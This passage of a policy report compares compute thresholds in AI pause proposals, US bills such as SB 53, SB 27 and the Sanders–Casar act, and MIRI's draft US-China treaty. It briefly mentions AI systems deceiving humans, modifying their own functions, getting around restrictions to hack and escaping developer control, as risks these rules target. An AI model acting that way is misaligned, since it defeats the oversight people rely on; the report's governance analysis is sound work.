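|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6× (range 1–50×) | 15 months |
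| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10× (range 2–50×) | 12 months |

The ranges are wide because there is little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute requires knowing how much extra compute raises capability when the methods stay the same. Only three families of models, all from Meta, had enough data to show this. The estimated gain from better methods is 4× a year based on one family and 20× based on another.

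MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute to date, and measures how steeply the line falls. This is close to what a pause authority needs to know, but each line is based on few models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho warns that such lines have sometimes produced absurd results, including one of 30,000× a year. He also cautions that the 2024 estimate assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the estimate, has argued that correcting this could reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho's best guess is the 10× in the table.

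Gundlach and colleagues question whether any single rate exists. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced, and found that its advantage grew with the size of the run. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers using more compute, which made a few old inventions more valuable. If so, a pause that capped compute would also slow progress below the cap. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18, and they did not test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gains.

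### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 analysis that found the step to reasoning models was as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Another analysis found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

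The EU's rules count the operations spent on reinforcement learning, so developers cannot use it to keep compute out of the total. But if an operation adds more capability in post-training than in pre-training, two models with the same total can differ widely in capability.

No training threshold counts the compute that customers use to run a finished model. A reasoning model can use more compute on a question by writing out a longer chain of steps or by trying several answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models above it. DeepSeek's V4 models are a partial example, since V4-Flash took a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute but matches it on some reasoning tasks when it reasons for longer. However, many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and users pay for the extra compute every time,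 whereas a developer pays for training once.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold as one remedy. A rule could cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models above perhaps 10^24 whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. This would have covered R1 and both V4 models. A regulator would still have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and almost every leading developer now trains models to reason. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold rules, found none that attach duties to inference itself.

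### Learning from stronger models

A developer can also save compute by training a model on another model's answers. An early example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the reasoning of a model from the R1 series. It then used R1 to write a dataset and trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on it to make them reasoning models, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. The American company Thinking Machines began post-training its model Inkling with data from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

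Some developers train their models on the outputs of rivals' closed models without permission. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such attempts to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. If DeepSeek's models were trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, their low training compute understates the compute needed to reach the same ability from scratch.

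During a pause, no new large teacher models would be trained, so distillation would mainly spread capabilities that existed when the pause began. Any further capabilities would have to come from other methods.

### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports her argument that nobody knows well how risk depends on compute and that the link shifts quickly. It also quotes her judgement that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that inference can change what a model can do without adding to its training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released a few months later, fits her argument well.

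Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which regulators can update. Missing V3 is a modest failure for a first filter, since the European Commission can still add such a model to the systemic-risk category after assessing it.

Erben and colleagues, including Heim, would use that filter only to identify the most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability over time, because better algorithms make this increasingly difficult. They also acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and inference.

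### Whether the reply works for a pause

A pause meant to keep AI below some level of capability has to use its threshold to represent that level year after year, which Erben and colleagues advise against. It also has no second stage in which an examiner can correct errors in the threshold, because the model to be tested does not exist until the run is over.

Updating the threshold is also harder than the reply suggests. Regulators learned what 3.3 × 10^24 operations could achieve when DeepSeek published V3, and by then anyone could download it. A threshold lowered in response to such evidence will always miss the model that provided it, and nobody can recall every downloaded copy. A pause authority would have to lower its threshold ahead of the evidence, at a rate it can only guess. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about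 10^24 after two years. If it improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^23.

In one respect, the DeepSeek models are weaker evidence against a pause than against a reporting rule, because they mostly caught up with existing capabilities and a pause is chiefly meant to prevent new ones. A threshold set far below the compute used to train the best existing models would therefore leave some time before a permitted run could overtake them. Suppose the best model had taken 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, as Grok-3 did, and the pause capped new runs at 10^25. Developers would need to become 46 times as efficient to match it, which would take three and a half years if efficiency rose threefold a year, or 20 months if it rose tenfold a year. With a cap of 10^24, it would take five and a half years or 32 months. These times would be longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right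 about small runs, and shorter if developers can train new models on the outputs of existing ones.

The lower cap gains time by covering many more projects. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations at V3's efficiency costs about $1.7 million, which many universities and small companies can afford. Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, and concludes that monitoring has to extend to more and more of the world's compute. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation can complete 10^24 operations in 29 days, and MIRI points out that a thousand chips are much less noticeable than the 100,000 that might carry out a run of 10^26.

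MIRI favours a low threshold anyway, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take. It describes even 10^24 as "a gamble" that existing algorithms and data are not good enough to produce superintelligence within that limit. The uncertainty about compute and risk that Hooker describes is thus MIRI's reason for caution. Judging by DeepSeek's models, she is right about any fixed threshold, and the reply that thresholds are only a filter does not defend one that decides by itself what is forbidden. A pause could still use a compute threshold if it started well below the frontier and could be lowered, but each reduction would stop more harmless work.

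## American laws and bills: three ways to say what is covered

American lawmakers have used three tests to decide who an AI rule covers: the number of operations in a training run, the abilities of the finished model, and the size of the company that made it. Most of the 2026 bills and drafts combine at least two. A company could therefore be free to train under one bill and face a ban under another.

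### Rules that only required reports

The revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, but it did not require them to get permission to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations.

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), also requires reports rather than a halt. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a basic transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a fuller framework for managing risk.

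Committee amendments added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law raised the figure to $500 million.

The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. Two federal drafts from 2026 use the same figures.

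A new California bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations. *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the bill, reports that AB 1 would also place outside evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

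### The Sanders–Casar bill: what a model can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and the two have different tests for what is covered.

The pause would apply to "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one S. 2938 uses for "advanced" AI. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

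Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Whether the permanent ban covers a system depends on what the system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

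The ban extends to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

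A test based on traits could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the pause's threshold. But because the traits show only after training, a developer could finish a run that seemed lawful and end up with an illegal system. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out, and they reach 20 years in prison in some cases. A cautious company would have to predict a model's abilities before training it and leave a wide margin for error.

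Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects that models already in use have the forbidden traits. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period it had studied, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could dispute whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but the ban would cover a system that automates research either way.

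According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" from AI systems, so the sponsors seem to expect that companies could keep some models after changing them. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI. But possessing a model would still be illegal until the company had removed the trait. If Reason is right about current models, the ban would go much further than a pause on new training runs, because it would also stop people from using existing models.

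Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need its own definition. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the September bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027.

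Sanders had earlier proposed a moratorium that would be easier to check because inspectors can see construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Companies could still train models in existing data centres.

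### SB 27: how much a company spends

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow the largest developers without forbidding any particular training run. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the backing of the state's attorney general, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package that day included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

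The bill covers what it calls very large frontier developers. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), these are companies that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but also describe its weaknesses in detail.

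From 1 April 2027, a covered company could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean proposed, a company with 100,000 H100s could use 15,000 of them for research. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. A company with a million H100s could do ten times as much, and any company could raise its research allowance by buying more chips to serve customers, so the cap sets no maximum size for a training run.

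The bill also contains a deployment lag, whose length is blank too. The lag is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. It would start after the last change to the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any further training would restart it. During the lag, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

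From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. Mowshowitz writes that its powers could include absolute limits on capability, which would bring the bill closer to a pause. He endorses the bill because he thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away. He says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation.

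Lifland and colleagues identify the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as the main gap. They argue that a new model below that line could already beat the older, larger models that companies could still use for research under a lag of several months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro supports this, since it was pre-trained just below the line and is only months behind the frontier. With a six-month lag, a company might lose little by using a model of that size for its research.

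The spending test has a similar problem, because it counts only research and development on models above 10^25 operations. A company could fall below $1 billion by moving enough of its work to smaller models. It could also rely on startups, which could use its newest models for AI research without a lag and without adding to its capped compute.

Companies would also have some control over the reported percentage, because the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research in 16-bit arithmetic and the other half to serve customers in 8-bit arithmetic, which typically runs twice as fast. If the company counted every operation equally, research would appear to take a third of its compute.

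The bill requires companies to report monthly on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own until then. They hope the bill might delay AI development by a year or so, though they call this quite optimistic, and they fear that even a cap that starts in April 2027 could be too late.

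### The federal drafts: revenue and imminent harm

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is closer to SB 53. Its safety duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These companies would have to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

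The draft matters to California's bills because, for three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current minimum standard for state laws into "a federal ceiling". By December nobody had formally introduced the draft, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposals. If it does, a duty to publish documents might replace SB 27's limits on research compute.

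*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) describes a draft federal law, circulated by Anthropic, that would allow the government to stop individual models. An outside evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge could do so only if the model threatened death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

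Under the draft, the government would have to show that a particular system was about to cause a catastrophe, whereas a pause stops a whole class of training runs before anyone knows which would be dangerous. The News International notes that the draft sets a high bar and comes from a company it would regulate. It also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Trahan and Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

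### Whether 10^25 operations is too low

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) does not name the bill he meant, but his remarks followed an appeal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for federal safety legislation. Sacks said the figure was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so rules for advanced AI would cover developers of less capable systems, and large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

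Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 operations shows that this threshold covers developers well beyond the leading laboratories. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, compared with $1.7 billion for 10^27. Most independent developers could not afford $17 million, but a well-funded startup could.

The effect on a startup depends on the duties attached to the threshold. A reporting rule would take some of its staff's time. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop it, like every other developer, from training larger models. But a pause could protect the leading developers' position if they could keep selling models that had taken a hundred times as much compute to train.

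One argument for keeping the threshold low is that smaller developers can do more than their compute would indicate. A threshold of 10^27 operations would miss models like V4-Pro, whose training took about a hundredth of that.

Lawmakers can also keep the low threshold and exempt small companies, as SB 27 does with its $1 billion spending test. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz rejects the claim that such rules favour large companies. He argues that SB 27 and AB 1 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

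Revenue and spending tests can exempt different companies. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing on sale has no revenue, so it would avoid the heavier duties in SB 53 and the Obernolte–Trahan draft. SB 27 would cover it if it spent enough on large models. Spending better reflects how much AI research a company does, although revenue is easier to check from ordinary accounts.

However, any exemption based on developer size weakens a pause. SB 27 is meant to slow the leading developers, so it can leave out smaller ones. A pause meant to stop anyone from reaching a certain capability would have to cover any small company that could reach it cheaply.

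Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability needs no compute threshold, because courts can hold a company responsible whatever the size of its model. It may make developers more careful, but it would not identify in advance which runs they must stop.

### One company under each test

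A hypothetical startup has trained its largest model with 3 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s, which would take 87 days at 40% utilisation. In the past year it spent $300 million on research and development and earned $200 million in revenue. Its model can automate a good deal of AI research but poses no imminent threat of catastrophe.

| Rule or proposal | Test | Main effect | Would it apply? |
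|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Reports | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Model above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Reports and risk frameworks | No |
| AB 1 (bill) | Model above 10^25 | Stricter version of SB 53 | Yes, though some duties may depend on revenue |
| Sanders–Casar pause (bill) | System at or above 10^25 | Halt until federal rules exist | Yes |
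| Sanders–Casar ban (bill) | Any of six precursor traits | Permanent ban | Yes |
| SB 27 (bill) | Model above 10^25 and more than $1 billion in research spending | Compute cap and deployment lag | No |
| Obernolte–Trahan (draft) | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Risk framework | No |
| Anthropic's proposal (draft) | Imminent catastrophic threat | Suspension by a judge | No |

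The startup's cluster has a peak speed of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the executive order's hardware threshold. SB 53 would cover the startup's model only if training it took more than three times as much compute.

If the company grew and spent $1.2 billion a year on models above 10^25 operations, SB 27 would limit its research even though the existing model was unchanged. If it had instead kept every model to 9 × 10^24 operations, AB 1 and the Sanders–Casar pause would not apply, and neither would SB 27, however much it spent. The ban on precursor traits would still apply, but the authorities would first have to find out what the model could do.

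## A draft US-China treaty: banning runs above 10^24 operations

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published the most detailed text yet for a pause on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, with commentary and arms control precedents. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the pause could last for decades. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

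Under Article II, the coalition assumes that any unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a particular model could do. This avoids the main difficulty with the Sanders–Casar ban, under which a company might learn only after training that its model was illegal.

### The limits

The draft sets four limits, three on training runs and one on hardware:

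- No training run may use more than 10^24 operations.
- No post-training run may use more than 10^23 operations.
- Any run above 10^22 operations needs approval in advance and is open to monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit.

Training even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smallest of the recent Chinese models discussed earlier, took two and a half times the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. The draft counts operations either in the format the chips used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by performing fewer but more precise operations.

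To start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model and stop the run if its abilities look worrying. The body can also use tests of these smaller models to decide whether the limits are still low enough.

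MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a more lenient version of this article on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their Article IV lets a developer go ahead if the authority has not replied after 30 days, although the authority can extend the deadline.

The limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. In mid-2025, MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but treats any further training of them as post-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, MIRI's limit is less than a hundredth of the compute that the EU's test for significant changes would allow.

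The draft does not specify whether the operations in several post-training runs on one model are added together. If they are not, a developer could improve an old model without approval through many runs of just under 10^22 operations each.

### Why sixteen chips

The hardware limit is meant to make a banned run impractical on unregistered chips. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. MIRI assumes that a run achieves half of this, so 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second:

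10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same chips would need 18 days and five years.

The limits on chips and operations work less well together for post-training. Someone with sixteen unregistered H100s could exceed the post-training limit of 10^23 operations after 73 days.

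Several small groups of chips could also train one model together. Twenty groups of 16 would need only 37 days to reach 10^24 operations if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids this by treating chips that share a job as one cluster, wherever they are. It also caps a cluster's total memory to make such training harder.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register anything. Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update their registers every 90 days. A large data centre could stay where it was under the same owner. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters at a limit of 16 chips.

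### Exemptions and changes to the limits

The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. Some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, and others could get approval more or less automatically. The book's version requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council for each exception, but the November draft lets the technical body decide unless a council member objects.

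At first, the Executive Council would have two members, the United States and China. It would appoint a Director-General to run the technical body, which could propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

MIRI presents the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But it would also let either country block reductions in the compute limit, which would become necessary as algorithms improved. A government whose companies were doing well just below the limit would have a reason to object.

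### Why the limit is below the 2025 frontier

MIRI argues for a low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model. Companies use scaling laws to predict a large model's error from small trial runs, but the predicted error does not directly show whether the model will have a particular ability, such as doing AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

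MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and says the driver should brake hard. It believed the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but might be close to some dangerous abilities. Setting the limit below the compute used to train those models leaves a margin for error.

The margin also has to cover the time needed to negotiate. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after it wrote the draft, by which time a run of 10^24 operations would produce a better model. A run of that size probably does so already. If the compute needed for a given performance has fallen threefold a year, matching DeepSeek-V3 now takes about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, well within the limit.

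The draft treaty controls training but largely leaves the use of existing models alone, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. MIRI warned that if models learned to automate AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive checks. METR estimates that using AI in research has sped up Anthropic's progress, which suggests that a treaty signed today would need rules on the use of existing models.

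### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on compute does not stop algorithms from improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three years to cover the same capability. MIRI thinks monitoring ordinary people's computers would be wrong even if it were possible, so it wants to slow the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

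Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. A jump like that could leave the limits far too high before anyone noticed. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would not affect it.

The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models and into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. An international office would decide which restricted topics scientists may study under supervision and which they may not study at all.

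American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people do the most important work. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. MIRI accepts that a small group with ordinary computers and a new idea might escape notice.

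### Other proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten found three other proposals for international agreements that give figures. The highest limits come from *A Narrow Path* (2025), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The third is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

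| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval or licence above | Hardware ban above | Hardware licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 per second (1,000 H100s) |

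MIRI's draft would ban a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which would not need a licence under the other three. David Sacks associated 10^27 operations with today's leading models, so a ban above that figure would hold training runs at about their present size. MIRI's ban would cut them to a thousandth of that size.

Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and AI that matches people in all areas. He would restrict running models as well as training them. Keep the Future Human describes chips that perform only a set amount of training or inference before their user needs a new licence, so an authority could switch a model off by withholding the licence. Another option is a speed limit on running models. Aguirre also counts computation unusually broadly. If a model learned from text that other models generated, Keep the Future Human traces the computation back through those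 models until it reaches material that a person has changed significantly. Much of the computation used to train a teacher model would apparently count towards its student's total, whereas the EU's rules leave it out.

Miotti had previously worked on *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, meant to reduce the risks of developing advanced AI. In *A Narrow Path*, the hardware ban is stricter in practice than the ban on training runs, because the largest legal cluster, running at peak speed, would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. The largest cluster allowed under Aguirre's proposal could do it in 116 days. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, but they don't set a threshold in operations for those changes.

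Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop the training of uncontrollably powerful AI. They focus on building the means to enforce a limit, such as chips that shut down after a set number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 operations as this proposal's strict limit, but the proposal cites that number as an example of a threshold regulators have used to trigger closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it whenever a model used less compute to match earlier results on a broad set of tests.

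### The cost to ordinary research

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. A run of 10^22 would then cost around $10,000, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A university group doing a run of that size would need written permission from two governments, whose inspectors would have to travel to its data centre. It could not test a new training method at that scale unless the method was already on the approved list. MIRI says hobbyists would not cross this threshold by accident, but many academic projects would plan runs above it.

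MIRI acknowledges that its plan gives up useful AI, hurts industry and financial markets, and restricts research in a way that is "normally a bad idea". It argues that companies could still sell today's models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the losses. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that a short pause would be enough, has little reason to accept a limit this low.

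A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation of the thresholds made the opposite complaint, that superintelligence might take only 10^20 operations, or 27 hours on one H100. No government could police runs that small, so the reader argued that a plan should not depend on policing them. MIRI's restrictions on research are a partial answer, since someone would first have to discover how to train such a system with so little compute.

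### Inspectors and secrets

Foreign inspectors would have continuous access to most large data centres. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also own clusters of more than 16 H100s, and the draft allows lighter or more automated checks at sensitive sites. MIRI recognises that other countries might find this unfair. Lighter checks would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

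The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each one needs the Executive Council's unanimous consent, so as long as the United States and China both sit on the council, each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and informants. The draft protects informants by offering them asylum.

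Critics also worry that a state could use registers of chips and researchers to control its own citizens. MIRI accepts that the draft treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but expects a greater risk without it, because between one and ten people might end up holding the power of the first superintelligence. That argument holds only if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it, and MIRI itself doubts that anyone could.

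### Political will

MIRI says that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. It suggests starting with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and adding binding limits later. It also argues that a halt by one country alone would not be useful. It estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

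To encourage countries to join, the draft would let members keep making, buying and using AI chips under supervision, while other countries would lose access to them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

The draft treaty backs these rules with the threat of force. If sanctions failed, any member with credible evidence that a facility was being used to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. MIRI's commentary describes this as a last resort that makes the other rules believable. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a strike on its own soil because it had signed a treaty, so the threat may deter them less than the draft assumes.

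### Gan's model: less time to respond as compute grows

Even if both countries signed willingly, each would need to catch the other cheating early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how the time available for this changes during a pause. Gan was testing proposals like Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, but MIRI's draft has the same problem.

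The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of these left to use as the gap closes. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months for a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins. But both countries keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close the same gap, so it catches up in less time.

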